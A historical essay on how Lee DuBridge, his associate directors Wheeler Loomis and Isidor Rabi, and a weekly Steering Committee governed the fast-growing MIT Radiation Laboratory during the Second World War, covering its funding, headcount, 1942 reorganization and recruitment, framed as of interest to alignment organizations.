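# Lee DuBridge and the Steering Committee of the MIT Radiation Laboratory: how a fast-growing wartime laboratory was governed, and what an alignment organization could take from it

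## The Radiation Laboratory and its rapid growth

The Radiation Laboratory was a civilian laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that developed microwave radar for the Allied forces in the Second World War. It opened in November 1940 with about 15 physicists, had 3,897 employees by August 1945, and closed at the end of that year. Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester, directed it throughout, with two associate directors and a Steering Committee of mostly working physicists that met weekly. How they ran it is of practical interest to fast-growing research organizations, including those working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended.

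The Radiation Laboratory's name was a cover. It suggested nuclear physics, the subject of Ernest Lawrence's laboratory of the same name at Berkeley. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later radar laboratory at the same university, outsiders thought nuclear physics too immature to affect the war.

### Radar and the magnetron

Radar locates things by radio echo. A transmitter sends out a pulse lasting perhaps a millionth of a second, then stays silent for a few thousandths of a second while a receiver beside it picks up reflections. The pulse travels out and back at the speed of light, c, so an echo that arrives after a time t comes from a distance of ct/2. *Radar* (1945), the American government's public account of the subject, by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, gives the example of an object 1,000 yards away, whose echo comes back in about six millionths of a second.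 The antenna concentrates the pulses into a beam like a searchlight's. The echo is strongest when the beam points straight at the target, which shows the target's direction.

Shorter wavelengths narrow that beam, since beam width is proportional to wavelength for an antenna of a given size. Britain's early airborne sets worked at 1.5 meters. At 10 centimeters, the same antenna would give a beam one-fifteenth as wide, making it easier to distinguish neighboring aircraft and reducing stray echoes. On the ground, engineers could get a narrow beam from long waves by building an enormous antenna, but a night fighter couldn't carry one.

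Radar researchers in several countries understood this well before 1940, but they had no adequate source of power. According to the Joint Board, no known generator produced more than about a hundredth of the power a radar set needed at wavelengths much below 1.5 meters. The US Army's Signal Corps laboratories tried microwaves (here, waves a few centimeters long) in the early 1930s but got echoes only from nearby targets.

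John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, solved the power problem in February 1940 with the cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that fit in the palm of a hand. That September, a British mission under Henry Tizard brought one to Washington as part of an exchange of military secrets. Stever, a physicist who joined the laboratory in 1941, writes in his memoir *In War and Peace* (2002) that the visitors said the tube produced ten kilowatts at a wavelength of ten centimeters. That was roughly a thousand times the output of the best American tube at that wavelength. Tests at Bell Telephone Laboratories soon measured about 15 kilowatts. A usable radar set still needed a receiver, an antenna, a display and dozens of other parts that did not yet exist for microwaves, and developing them would take a large group of people.

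### Who paid for it, and why it was civilian

The laboratory's money came from a new federal agency, the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which President Roosevelt created on 27 June 1940 under the engineer Vannevar Bush to organize civilian research on weapons. The committee decided almost at once to place contracts with universities and companies rather than run its own laboratories. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) calls this a radical move for its time. A year later Roosevelt set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) above NDRC, again with Bush in charge. OSRD had money from Congress and a mandate to develop equipment as well as do research. From then on NDRC could only "advise and assist the Director," according to Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives.

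NDRC supervised radar research through its Microwave Committee. Its chairman was Alfred Loomis, a wealthy financier who had his own physics laboratory at Tuxedo Park, New York. Most of the members came from the big electrical companies. The committee and its British visitors chose three initial projects (a radar for night fighters, a radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns and a long-range navigation system) and agreed that physicists in one central laboratory should do the work. In December 1942 NDRC made the committee a full division, Division 14.

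MIT became the contractor more or less by accident. Karl Compton, its president and a member of NDRC, tells the story in Henney's *Index* (1953), the closing volume of the laboratory's technical series. Loomis's committee wanted a site near an airfield and the sea, and had drawn up a contract for a hangar at Bolling Field in Washington. The Army withdrew the hangar just before NDRC was to vote. Bush and Loomis then asked Compton whether MIT could immediately find 11,000 square feet of floor space and the use of a hangar at Boston's airport, and Compton's vice-president arranged both within a few hours. Compton thought it was lucky that the Washington plan failed, because no site there could have held the laboratory that followed.

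Being the contractor was expensive for MIT. It bought what the physicists needed without waiting for government purchasing procedures, and Washington repaid it so slowly that the university was at times several million dollars out of pocket. The problem was worst in the spring of 1941. The scientists were on one-year leaves from their own universities, which wanted to know by March or April whether they would return, but Congress did not vote the next year's money until the end of June. MIT guaranteed half a million dollars of salaries from its own funds, about half of what was needed, and Compton went to John D. Rockefeller Jr., who guaranteed another half million. Compton believed the staff would otherwise have broken up.

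DuBridge called the laboratory a "quasi-governmental agency" in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory* (1946). The government paid for it and set broad policy, while MIT employed the staff and supplied the buildings. He compared the Microwave Committee to a board of trustees.

The Army and Navy were busy trying to get their existing longer-wavelength radar onto ships and out to troops, which is partly why they left the more speculative problems to somebody else. Bush also made an argument from principle in his foreword to Baxter's *Scientists Against Time* (1968), the official history of OSRD, first published in 1946. He wrote that officers in wartime have no time to think deeply about technical matters, and that temporary civilian staff can take chances that career officials cannot.

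Bush was defending his own creation there, and Gross and Sampat advise caution with firsthand accounts of OSRD for that reason. For microwaves, the argument from principle looks weaker than the practical one, because the Signal Corps had been willing to take a risk on them years earlier and gave up because it lacked a suitable tube.

### Lee DuBridge

DuBridge was 39 when he took the job. According to Greenstein's memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, *Lee Alvin DuBridge* (1997), his family was poor and moved often, and he paid his way through Cornell College in Iowa with a scholarship and a job waiting on tables. He earned his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin in 1926 and spent about fifteen years studying the photoelectric effect, the release of electrons from a metal by light. The book he wrote on it with Arthur Hughes became a standard work for experimenters.

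In 1934 the University of Rochester made DuBridge a full professor and head of its physics department. There he changed fields and built a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles to break up atomic nuclei. Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron, advised him. DuBridge's group borrowed the metal for the magnet, got generating equipment and high-power tubes free, and raised $4,000 in cash from local donors. By 1936 the machine was running at 5 million electron volts. DuBridge became dean of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences in 1938.

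By 1940 DuBridge had run a department, a faculty and a technical project that needed both physicists and electrical engineers, and he was a good friend of Lawrence's. Lawrence, who sat on the Microwave Committee, had turned down the directorship himself. On 15 October 1940 Lawrence telephoned DuBridge from Loomis's apartment in New York and told him that the matter was very important but that he could not explain it. DuBridge took the train that evening and accepted the post the next day. He did not resign from Rochester, where the American Institute of Physics lists him as dean until 1942 and head of physics until 1946.

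DuBridge had no special knowledge of radar, and he recalled in Henney's volume that most of the laboratory's first physicists had never heard of microwaves or of detecting aircraft by radio. The committee still wanted physicists because British laboratories had done well with them, industry had already taken many of the radio engineers, and hardly any engineers had training in microwaves. Lawrence recruited heavily among cyclotron builders because a cyclotron, like a radar set, works by controlling large amounts of high-frequency electric power.

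### Headcount and money

Work started on 10 November 1940, several months before the contract with MIT was final. About one recruit arrived each day. Stever, who came in June 1941, got badge number 149.

| Date | Number | Who is in the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 1940 | about 15 | physicists at the opening meeting |
| Mid-December 1940 | about 36 | 30 physicists, three guards, two stockroom men and a secretary |
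| 7 December 1941 (Pearl Harbor) | over 400 | staff, in DuBridge's recollection |
| Early 1942 | about 500 | all employees |
| Start of 1943 | 1,700 | all employees, from Baxter |
| End of 1943 | 2,700 | all employees, from Baxter |
| August 1945 | 3,897 | all employees |

The last figure is often presented misleadingly. Greenstein writes that by 1945 the laboratory employed 4,000 scientists and engineers, which is more than three times the actual number. Of the 3,897 employees, 1,189 were "staff members," the laboratory's rank for scientists and engineers. The other 1,301 men and 1,407 women ranked below them and worked as technicians, mechanics, draftsmen, secretaries and clerks. Roughly equal numbers of these women held secretarial or clerical jobs and technical jobs that had traditionally gone to men. The mistake may go back to DuBridge, who wrote of "a staff numbering just under 4,000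 individuals" and evidently meant everyone on the payroll. In all, 6,215 people worked at the laboratory during the war.

The number of researchers is more useful than the total headcount for comparing the laboratory with a research organization today. DuBridge and his colleagues were coordinating about 1,200 researchers, with a little over two other employees for each. The scientific staff had grown about fortyfold from the 30 physicists of December 1940, and the total staff had grown more than a hundredfold.

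Baxter reports that some in NDRC argued that the laboratory had grown too large to work efficiently and that the government should divide it among several universities. The proposal failed, but in 1942 OSRD did give the work on jamming enemy radar to a separate laboratory at Harvard and some of the microwave research to one at Columbia.

Published budget figures vary, as published headcounts do. Greenstein says the annual budget reached $50 million, which is plausible for the final year, since MIT Lincoln Laboratory puts spending at the 1945 peak close to $4 million a month. Another published figure, $13 million a year, could fit only one of the early years. The contract total is a safer guide than either. MIT received $106.8 million in research contracts from OSRD, about 23 percent of the agency's research spending, and 94 percent of MIT's government contract work was radar research at the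 laboratory. Spread over the laboratory's 62 months, $106.8 million comes to about $21 million a year. The first contract was for $455,000.

### What the laboratory produced

The laboratory's physicists had a crude microwave radar working on the roof of an MIT building in January 1941 and another flying in a bomber by March. Yet the Joint Board notes that nobody delivered any microwave equipment for operational use in 1941. By June 1943, the Army and Navy had received nearly 6,000 sets of the laboratory's design and had 22,000 more on order, according to DuBridge's summary report, which Baxter quotes.

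By the end of the war the laboratory had finished, or at least begun, some 100 models of radar by DuBridge's count. Baxter's total is 150, but he includes systems that it only "helped to produce." Five are enough to give an idea of the range:

- The SCR-584 followed an aircraft automatically and aimed anti-aircraft guns at it. Gunners in England used it against German V-1 flying bombs.
- H2X drew a map of the ground on a screen, so that bombers could find a target through cloud.
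- Air-to-surface radar let patrol aircraft find submarines on the surface at night or in fog.
- Microwave Early Warning, the most powerful of the sets, detected aircraft up to 200 miles away.
- LORAN, the one major project that did not use microwaves, let ships and aircraft work out their position from the timing of radio pulses sent by stations on shore.

By the end of the war, over $1.5 billion worth of equipment that originated at the laboratory had been produced, and another billion dollars' worth was on order. Companies such as Philco, Raytheon and General Electric manufactured nearly all of the finished equipment, while the laboratory and its model shop built small batches for urgent use. MIT News is therefore wrong to say that the laboratory constructed the $1.5 billion of radar. The American Institute of Physics' *MIT Radiation Laboratory records, 1941-1991* credits the laboratory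 with designing almost half the radar deployed in the war. That is roughly consistent with the $3 billion that Gross and Sampat give for all American military purchases of radar by 1945.

The other half came from elsewhere, and DuBridge warned in Henney's volume against seeing the laboratory as the main source of radar research. It had started from British ideas and a British tube, and he thought that Bell Telephone Laboratories had contributed to nearly every part of the technology. He also doubted that "research laboratory" was the right description, since research in the true sense was a vital but small part of the work. He listed eleven functions, including helping manufacturers redesign sets for mass production, trying equipment out in battle, training its crews, and reporting faults back to Cambridge for the next design. At first the physicists mostly did research, built components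 and assembled them into test sets. By 1945 the laboratory had people at a dozen field stations around the world, with branches in England and Paris.

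## The director, his two deputies and the Steering Committee

DuBridge ran the laboratory with two associate directors, F. Wheeler Loomis and Isidor Rabi, and a Steering Committee made up mainly of division heads. The fullest official description of the arrangement is *Radar: Summary Report and HARP Project* (1946), by the National Defense Research Committee. DuBridge was the first of the volume's four named authors, so its praise of the laboratory's leaders is partly self-praise. It is more useful as a record of who reported to whom.

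Two pairs of names are easy to confuse. Alfred Loomis, the financier, headed the NDRC committee that supervised the laboratory. Wheeler Loomis, an unrelated physicist from the University of Illinois, served as associate director of the laboratory. The laboratory's Steering Committee was also separate from NDRC's steering committee, which approved the laboratory's first contract on 25 October 1940.

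### Who could decide what

Formal authority reached DuBridge by two routes, one of them through Washington. Bush, as director of OSRD, was answerable for everything, but he left the scientific program to NDRC, and NDRC left radar to Alfred Loomis as chief of Division 14. The division's committee gave DuBridge broad policy and budget policy, Alfred Loomis gave him more specific instructions, and the division's executive secretary gave him detailed administrative ones.

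The other route ran through MIT, which had signed the contract and had to ensure that the laboratory followed government rules. The university's office for outside contracts, the Division of Industrial Cooperation, delegated the laboratory's administration to DuBridge. He therefore answered to Alfred Loomis's division for the science and to Compton, as president of MIT, for campus and contract matters.

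DuBridge passed much of this authority on. By the later years of the war the division of powers was roughly this:

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Budget policy and the broad direction of research | Alfred Loomis and the Division 14 committee |
| Contract terms and accounts | OSRD's contracting officer and MIT |
| Buildings and campus security | MIT |
| Priorities among projects | The Steering Committee, after consulting the Army and Navy |
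| Personnel policy, pay and working conditions | Wheeler Loomis and his office |
| The general design of a new radar | The systems group concerned, with military officers |
| The design of a receiver, antenna or other part | The component group concerned |
| Coordination of one radar from first design to use in the field | A project engineer, named by the systems group |
| Whether to buy a radar in quantity | The Army or Navy |

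According to the National Defense Research Committee, every division head, group leader, section head and project engineer had full responsibility for his task and full authority "to take whatever steps were necessary to accomplish it." That can't have been literally true, because a project engineer needed a transmitter from one group and a receiver from another, and he had no authority over those groups, which had their own leaders and other customers. When two people with this authority disagreed, the natural place to take the matter was to the division heads, who met every week.

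### DuBridge's part

Greenstein describes DuBridge's style as "showing leadership rather than exerting authority." DuBridge listened, understood the problems well, and could be decisive in the end. Greenstein was an astronomer at Caltech, where DuBridge became president after the war, and he drew on an autobiography that DuBridge wrote for his family. His account is good evidence of DuBridge's habits at Caltech but weaker evidence of how he ran the wartime laboratory, although Greenstein says the style stayed the same all DuBridge's life.

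At least one wartime episode fits the description. In early 1942 some of the laboratory's leaders wanted to organize it by component and others by complete radar system. DuBridge heard both proposals and then devised a plan that combined them.

DuBridge later called his work at the laboratory largely administrative and said that he had not understood the complicated circuits. He was being modest, since he had helped to design an amplifier for tiny electric currents that other physicists used for years. But radar electronics advanced quickly after 1940, and a full-time director could easily have fallen behind. If so, he could not have settled a technical argument by knowing more than the people in it. He would have had to get them to explain the problem to him, which may be why colleagues remembered how he listened.

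DuBridge had been a dean at Rochester. In *Interview of Lee DuBridge* (Aaserud, 1986), he described that job as concerned with salaries, appointments, morale and the quality of the faculty. He also said that nothing in his graduate training had prepared him for a large administrative post.

DuBridge spent much of his time on work in Washington. Greenstein says he commuted there almost weekly, and he flew to Europe in 1943, 1944 and 1945. In Washington he dealt with NDRC and the armed services, and sat on a radar committee under the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint Allied command. He found this work strange at first. Before the war, his only contact with anything like the government had been a few undemanding committees of the National Research Council.

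Much of DuBridge's work on those trips was persuasion, because the laboratory could not make the Army or Navy order the radars it designed. Greenstein thought DuBridge's enthusiasm and clarity of expression were outstanding, and both probably helped him more in Washington than a knowledge of circuits would have.

A director who is out of town nearly every week has to give other people the power to make decisions, or the laboratory will stop whenever he leaves. When DuBridge addressed the staff at the end of the war, in August 1945, he singled out Wheeler Loomis for having run the laboratory's daily operations.

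### Wheeler Loomis and the word "no"

Early in 1941 DuBridge pleaded with Wheeler Loomis to come and help, and Loomis arrived that January. He was 51, twelve years older than DuBridge, and had run a physics department for longer. *Francis Wheeler Loomis* (Seitz, 1991) describes how he went to Illinois at the end of the 1920s and built up a distinguished young faculty there despite the Depression. He also knew something of the Army, having served in the First World War as an ordnance captain in charge of test-firing anti-aircraft guns and preparing the tables that gunners used to aim them.

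Loomis was responsible for personnel and administration. His office dealt with pay, travel, moving expenses, working conditions and what the National Defense Research Committee calls "a thousand-and-one minor matters." He also turned people down, and one member of the laboratory described the division of labor as DuBridge saying yes and Loomis saying no.

The arrangement in the joke does a lot for a director's standing. A laboratory growing as fast as this one always has more requests than it can grant. Space alone was a constant problem. By early 1942 the staff were working in five separate places, and they outgrew each new building soon after it opened. A director who personally answers every request for a room, an assistant or a raise will disappoint a large part of his staff within a year, and people who expect a refusal tend to stay away. DuBridge needed his scientists to come to him,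 because he relied on them to explain the technical questions, and he needed them to accept his ruling when it went against them. Because Loomis handled the refusals, DuBridge had more goodwill to draw on for the few decisions that only he could make.

The staff don't seem to have come to hate Loomis, though that was the obvious danger for the deputy. The official volume credits him with winning the respect and admiration of the entire laboratory, and rates his handling of personnel above any other factor in its good spirit. If DuBridge wrote that passage, he was praising his own deputy, but Seitz agrees that the staff respected both men and mentions the attention they gave to people of every rank. Seitz was hardly neutral either, since DuBridge had brought him to Rochester in the 1930s and Loomis later hired him at Illinois.

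One of Seitz's stories suggests that Loomis could refuse so many people and stay popular partly because they could rely on his promises. At Illinois, when a young physicist had an attractive offer from elsewhere, Loomis would occasionally promise a permanent post before he had one to give. The department called this "Loomis tenure," and Seitz says the promise was ironclad.

A subtler danger is that staff learn they can get the deputy's refusals reversed by going to the director, and the deputy's answers then lose their authority. The split works only if the director usually backs the deputy's refusals. It is unclear how often DuBridge backed Loomis's, but the joke would have made little sense if Loomis's answers had not normally stood.

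DuBridge needed Loomis, but he could also refuse people himself. In Goodstein's *Interview with Lee A. DuBridge* (1982), he describes closing Caltech's meteorology department soon after the war. Its head, Irving Krick, was running a private weather business on the campus with forecasting data that the government supplied free for teaching and research. Robert Millikan, DuBridge's famous predecessor, asked him to keep Krick. DuBridge told Millikan that he disagreed and took the matter to the trustees. He then told Krick that it would be best to wind the department up. Krick asked whether he was being invited to resign, and DuBridge replied that it would simplify matters a great deal.

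Greenstein, who saw DuBridge's presidency from the faculty, says that DuBridge could refuse a professor and keep his friendship. DuBridge had years of practice by then, but the Krick affair still suggests that the wartime division of work was a convenient way to use two people's time and temperaments, and that DuBridge made the serious refusals himself.

### Rabi as head of research and adviser to everyone

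Rabi came from Columbia University in the laboratory's first weeks and brought two of his students, Jerrold Zacharias and Norman Ramsey. He was the second associate director and headed the Research Division, the laboratory's only division devoted to advanced research. He was the most eminent scientist of the three and won the Nobel Prize in Physics for 1944 while working at the laboratory.

Rabi's informal role was probably as useful as his formal one. Anyone on the staff could bring him a technical problem. A young physicist who was stuck would ordinarily have asked his section head, who might have asked the group leader, and going to Rabi skipped those steps. It also gave the directors technical news that had not passed through the division heads, who had their own projects to protect. But an associate director's advice is harder to ignore than a colleague's, and the staff must have treated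 some of Rabi's advice as instructions.

Rabi had the command of technical detail that DuBridge said he himself lacked. He was also persuasive. DuBridge told Aaserud that officers often turned down an idea for a new radar because no written military requirement for it existed. The physicists then had to convince them that there ought to be one, and DuBridge remembered Rabi as especially good at this, an eloquent man who would pound the table.

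### The Steering Committee

The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) lists the Steering Committee's members as the director, the associate directors, and the heads and associate heads of the divisions. By 1945 the committee also included representatives of MIT, the NDRC and the Research Construction Company, the laboratory's model shop.

The committee met every week and grew with the laboratory until it had about twenty members. The three directors and twelve division heads made fourteen people, since Rabi was both. That left room for the outside representatives and only some of the associate heads, so the official list probably overstates the membership. Seitz gives a similar number for the laboratory's wartime leaders. He writes that Wheeler Loomis treasured a set of framed portraits of them, about twenty people in all.

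Only a few of the committee's twenty members came from MIT, although MIT employed the entire staff, because the laboratory's scientists had come from universities all over the country. As a result, people from outside MIT mostly ran the largest research project on its campus.

Three of the divisions dealt with business affairs, buildings and personnel, and their heads sat on the committee with the heads of the technical divisions. The people who would have to house and staff another radar project were therefore present when the physicists discussed taking it on.

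The committee reviewed the laboratory's general tasks and set priorities among projects after consulting the armed services. The laboratory was working on about twenty radar systems in the middle of 1942 and nearly fifty by the end of that year. The committee's twenty members met once a week and couldn't look closely at that many projects. They decided which ones should get scarce people and shop time, and left technical methods, such as how to build a better receiver, to the groups responsible.

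### Command, consensus or advice

Formally, the director alone was in command. MIT and Division 14 both delegated their authority to him, and the official description of that chain gives the Steering Committee no power of its own. The committee mattered because DuBridge chose to govern through it. Another director could have kept the same organization chart and made every decision himself, but he would have needed to spend less time in Washington than DuBridge did and know more about circuits.

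"Rule by consensus" describes the laboratory's mood better than its procedure. DuBridge told Aaserud that the laboratory began as a group of close scientific friends who called in their own friends, and that it stayed extremely congenial. Friends who share a purpose will often agree, but the official account mentions no rule requiring them to, and the work itself made such a rule unlikely. Setting priorities among fifty projects meant telling the people in charge of some of them to wait, and several of those people sat on the committee. If each had held a veto, the ranking would have been very hard to make. The 1942 reorganization also suggests that decisions didn't require everyone's agreement, since neither of the rival camps got the plan it had asked for.

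The division heads on the committee discussed a question, reached a conclusion and then carried it out themselves, because they were in charge of the people who would do the work. This is probably the most important feature of the arrangement, and it distinguishes the committee from an advisory board, where somebody else decides whether to act on the advice. A division head who had just argued over a decision did not need a memorandum explaining it, and he could not easily blame a distant management for it in front of his own staff.

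The National Defense Research Committee says that the Steering Committee operated as "a sort of cabinet," which is the best of the available labels. It resembled a British cabinet more than an American one, because British ministers settle policy together and then go back to their departments to apply it, whereas an American president may consult his cabinet or ignore it. But a British cabinet can force out a prime minister, and the Steering Committee's members had no evident means of removing DuBridge, whom Alfred Loomis and Lawrence had picked before the committee existed. It is uncertain whether he ever overruled a clear majority of them.

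### Independence from MIT and NDRC

Henry Guerlac, the laboratory's official historian, wrote that it had a "militantly defended autonomy" from both MIT and NDRC, and that it came close to "a scientist's dream of a scientific republic." Guerlac also wrote the official volume with three others, so he knew the laboratory well and wrote as something of an insider. He finished his history within about two years of the war, but it did not appear until 1987. DuBridge told Aaserud that publishers had turned it down because they thought the public had read enough about wartime science.

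He was right that the scientists had unusual freedom. MIT looked after the buildings, security and accounts and left the technical direction alone. The armed services did not command the laboratory. According to the US National Academies, the plan from the start was for civilian scientists to run it without reporting directly to the military, roughly as the British did. DuBridge contrasted his laboratory, in talking to Aaserud, with the main British radar laboratory, whose physicists, unlike his own, were civil servants, and with the US Army and Navy laboratories, where technically trained officers were in charge.

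Some of this freedom came from how the contract divided responsibility. DuBridge had two superiors, but Division 14 had no authority over the campus and MIT had none over the scientific program, so neither could easily take control of the whole laboratory. It helped that Compton both ran MIT and sat on NDRC, though he had enough doubts about the overlap to stay out of the formal decision to place the laboratory at MIT.

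Seitz says that one of the main tasks of DuBridge and Wheeler Loomis was to protect the laboratory from "meddling from Washington," and that they did it with perfect tact. Guerlac's "militantly" is hard to reconcile with Seitz's "tact" unless DuBridge and Loomis were firm about the substance and polite about everything else, which is quite possible. By going to Washington every week, DuBridge also gave officials there less reason to come to Cambridge and supervise.

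### The limits of the republic

Unlike the citizens of most republics, the laboratory's staff did not choose who governed them. Fewer than one in fifty of the scientists and engineers sat on the Steering Committee, and the directors and the committee decided who would lead the divisions. Guerlac's phrase makes sense as a description of the laboratory's freedom from outside control, but it is little guide to how much say an ordinary member had inside.

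About seven in ten employees, including nearly all of the women, ranked below the staff members and had no part in the government that Guerlac admired. A few women held research posts, but when DuBridge described the workforce to Aaserud, he spoke of women as clerks and technicians, and said that a great many assembled electronic circuits. According to the official volume, every employee found the laboratory "a fine place to work." Perhaps most did, but that claim came from the leaders, and it doesn't show that employees had a say in how the laboratory was run.

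Physicists ran the laboratory, although much of its work was engineering. Guerlac called it "a physicist's world, run for, and as completely as possible by, physicists." DuBridge told Aaserud that practically all the group leaders and division heads were physicists because he had hired his friends in physics. Frederick Terman, the engineer who directed the separate laboratory at Harvard for jamming enemy radar, had hired his friends in engineering, and the two places had quite different characters as a result. Recruiting through friends gave DuBridge a committee whose members already trusted one another, but it also made a capable engineer whom none of them knew less likely to join it.

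Alfred Loomis and his outside committee set budget policy, and the Steering Committee could not overrule them. Loomis also contributed technical ideas. He devised the scheme for LORAN navigation and proposed that the anti-aircraft radar use conical scanning, in which the beam traces a small cone around the target so that the set can detect which way the target is drifting. His committee had chosen the laboratory's first three projects and ordered sample components from industrial laboratories before DuBridge's physicists had settled in.

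Alfred Loomis's Division 14 and the Radiation Laboratory depended on each other, which helps to explain why Loomis did not use his power more heavily. About 80 percent of the money the division placed in contracts went to the laboratory. He could have refused DuBridge a particular request, but he couldn't have moved the work elsewhere without wrecking the division's program.

OSRD's authority was clearer toward the end. On OSRD's instructions, the laboratory began closing down its long-term research before Japan surrendered, and by then it had taken on no new long-term projects for some time.

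Guerlac wrote that the laboratory's only limitation was the supply of scientists. The laboratory did not fully control that supply. In the spring of 1944 the director of the military draft in Massachusetts demanded fifty of its men, and neither DuBridge nor the Steering Committee could refuse him. Compton wrote to the Undersecretary of War that morale had reached "an all-time low" and that his most effective colleagues were worrying mostly about the draft. The men stayed because Bush and OSRD intervened in Washington.

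## How people were assigned and leaders chosen

DuBridge and the Steering Committee fitted the laboratory's structure to the people available to lead it. When they set up the divisions in March 1942, they first identified the people they trusted to run one, then decided how many divisions to have and what each should cover. The more common method is to list the jobs first and then find people to fill them.

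*Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022), an article on the electronics hobbyist website Hackaday, quotes DuBridge as saying that "the organization was built around the men available." It gives no source, so the exact words are uncertain. The substance agrees with Guerlac's official history, which attributes the number of divisions to the supply of capable leaders.

The method suited the work. Every radar needed a transmitter, a receiver and an antenna, so one badly led division could delay every set in the building. Hardly anyone in 1942 had led a large group that worked on microwaves, so although DuBridge could easily create a new division, he could not count on finding someone to run it.

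### The sections of 1940

In November 1940 the first physicists split the problem into seven sections, most of them for a single part such as the antenna or the receiver, and added an eighth to fit the parts together. They then joined whichever section they liked. Rabi recalled that they "chose up just like a baseball team."

Letting people choose their own sections was reasonable for a group of fifteen to thirty. Almost none of them knew anything about microwaves, so a manager would have had little expertise to divide among the sections, and anyone who chose badly could walk across the room and join another.

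### March 1942

By early 1942 the laboratory had about 500 employees. DuBridge thought it would have to grow to about 3,000 to handle everything it now did besides research, and that estimate proved too low.

The dispute was over whether to group staff by component or by complete radar. Under the component plan, one group would design receivers for every radar, another would design antennas, and so on. Under the other plan, each radar would have its own team with all the specialists it needed.

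Both sides had a strong case. Baxter puts the eventual number of radars at nearly fifty. Giving each its own team would have required nearly fifty people who could design a good microwave receiver, and the laboratory did not have them. A single receiver group could serve every project and apply what it learned on one to the next. But if the laboratory contained only component groups, nobody would be responsible for making a whole radar work, and a receiver group serving fifty projects could always justify delaying one of them.

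DuBridge compromised by keeping the component groups and putting related ones together in divisions. He put the groups building complete radars in other divisions, each under a single head. DuBridge told Aaserud that, after this change, people building a radar would take a problem to the receiver group and ask for something better. At other times, he said, the receiver group had already made something better and looked for a radar to try it in.

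The compromise did not settle how many divisions there should be or where the boundaries between them should fall. DuBridge and the committee settled both questions by naming the "top people" and drawing the divisions around them. On that principle, someone who could manage a wide range of work would get a wide division, and a subject with no strong leader of its own would go under the head of a neighboring division.

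The committee was in a good position to judge the candidates because it had been able to watch some of them at work for sixteen months. If scientists and engineers made up the same share of employees as in 1945, there were about 150 of them, few enough for the committee's members to know most of them personally. Judging candidates would have been much harder in 1945, when the laboratory had 1,189 scientists and engineers.

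Robert Bacher, a nuclear physicist from Cornell University, was one of the people they chose. He had been running the work on indicators, the part of a radar that displays the echoes to the operator, before the divisions had names. He then headed the division that dealt with incoming signals. In *Robert Bacher* (Aaserud, 1986), he said that some of the people working under him were technically much better at the work than he was. If he was right, the committee did not simply promote the best engineer in each subject.

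In Hackaday's quotation, DuBridge also dismisses charts based on "so-called logic," but he seems to have exaggerated. Bacher described one division for transmitting components, under Milton White of Princeton, one for receiving components, and several for complete systems. An engineer who had never met White or Bacher would probably have proposed something similar, because a radar has a transmitter and a receiver. The available leaders affected the number of divisions and their boundaries more than the basic plan.

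### Junior people in charge

Many of the laboratory's leaders were very young. Norman Ramsey was about 25 in the autumn of 1940 and had just taken a post at the University of Illinois, at a rank below instructor. He and his wife had bought furniture and expected to stay for life, but six weeks later he left for the Radiation Laboratory.

Norman Ramsey recalled that very junior people with a talent for running a group were soon running one, and later a division (*Norman Ramsey*, Hoddeson, 1978). He was speaking of several wartime laboratories, including the Radiation Laboratory, and attributed this to their rapid expansion, which created many different things to do.

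Ramsey's responsibilities grew quickly. In 1942 the laboratory sent him to Washington, where he worked for Edward Bowles, the Secretary of War's adviser on radar. One weekend an Air Force major called him in to help write a three-year plan for buying radar, due Monday morning. Ramsey knew the equipment and the major knew how many aircraft there would be. They decided, for example, that every aircraft should have a radar altimeter and that one in ten should have equipment for bombing blind. The total came to about a billion dollars, and Ramsey said that the services eventually bought approximately what was in the plan.

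The laboratory could also test a person's ability to lead by starting them on a small project. Gerald Tape, another young physicist from Cornell, joined in February 1942 and was soon leading a project with two technical men, an aircraft and a borrowed radar. A failure would have done little harm, and his superiors could see how he managed before they gave him anything larger.

Such promotions were easier because the laboratory's staff were civilians. Bacher told Aaserud that officers who staff a laboratory are graded both by military rank and by their ability to do the job, and that the two gradings conflict. The Radiation Laboratory did not have to match jobs to military rank. University rank could have caused the same problem, but Ramsey's career suggests that it counted for little.

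Recollections like Ramsey's probably make the method look better than it was. He remembered the people who rose, many of whom became university presidents or research directors. Historians have had less reason to interview the young physicists who ran a group badly.

### Hiring and pay

Wheeler Loomis's office controlled personnel policy and the terms on which people came, but because the work was secret, the scientists had little choice but to find many of the recruits themselves. In late October 1940, some 600 physicists gathered in Boston for a nuclear physics conference, and Alfred Loomis and Compton invited about two dozen of them to lunch at a club. The guests learned what the laboratory was for only after signing secrecy agreements.

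Tape learned even less before he accepted. In *Gerald F. Tape* (Nebeker, 1991), he described how Bacher, who had led his research group at Cornell, came back at Christmas 1941 and advised him to join the Laboratory. When Tape objected that he knew nothing about the work there, Bacher told him he would like it, and Tape left for the Laboratory by the first of February. He learned that the work was on radar the day he arrived, and a stranger could hardly have recruited him with so little information.

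Experience in timing neutrons, which Bacher had been doing at Cornell, was useful background, as was cyclotron building. A neutron with an energy of one electron volt takes about 72 millionths of a second to travel a meter, about as long as a radar echo takes to return from a target seven miles away. The electronic circuits for measuring both times were closely related, and Willy Higinbotham, a Cornell graduate student who was expert in them, followed Bacher to the laboratory almost immediately.

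The laboratory was willing to negotiate terms. Bacher had a neutron experiment in progress whose results disagreed with earlier ones, and he told DuBridge and Wheeler Loomis that he must either finish it before coming or keep it going part-time. They preferred to have him at once, so every third week he left Boston on Thursday night, worked at Cornell until Monday and then returned.

According to Seitz, Loomis filled the vacant posts in his Illinois department slowly after the war because he would not compromise on quality. He could not have been so patient at the Radiation Laboratory, which added about 1,250 people in 1942 alone, or 24 a week, most of them technicians and office workers. To choose the scientists among them, he must often have relied on the word of a colleague who had worked with the candidate.

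Pay was harder to get right. University scientists on leave received salaries linked to what their own institutions had paid them, while people from industry received more. This meant the laboratory didn't have to decide each new arrival's salary individually, but it led to large differences in pay. Even among universities, salaries varied widely. Ramsey's post at Illinois paid about $2,700 a year, and DuBridge's salary at Rochester had reached $5,500.

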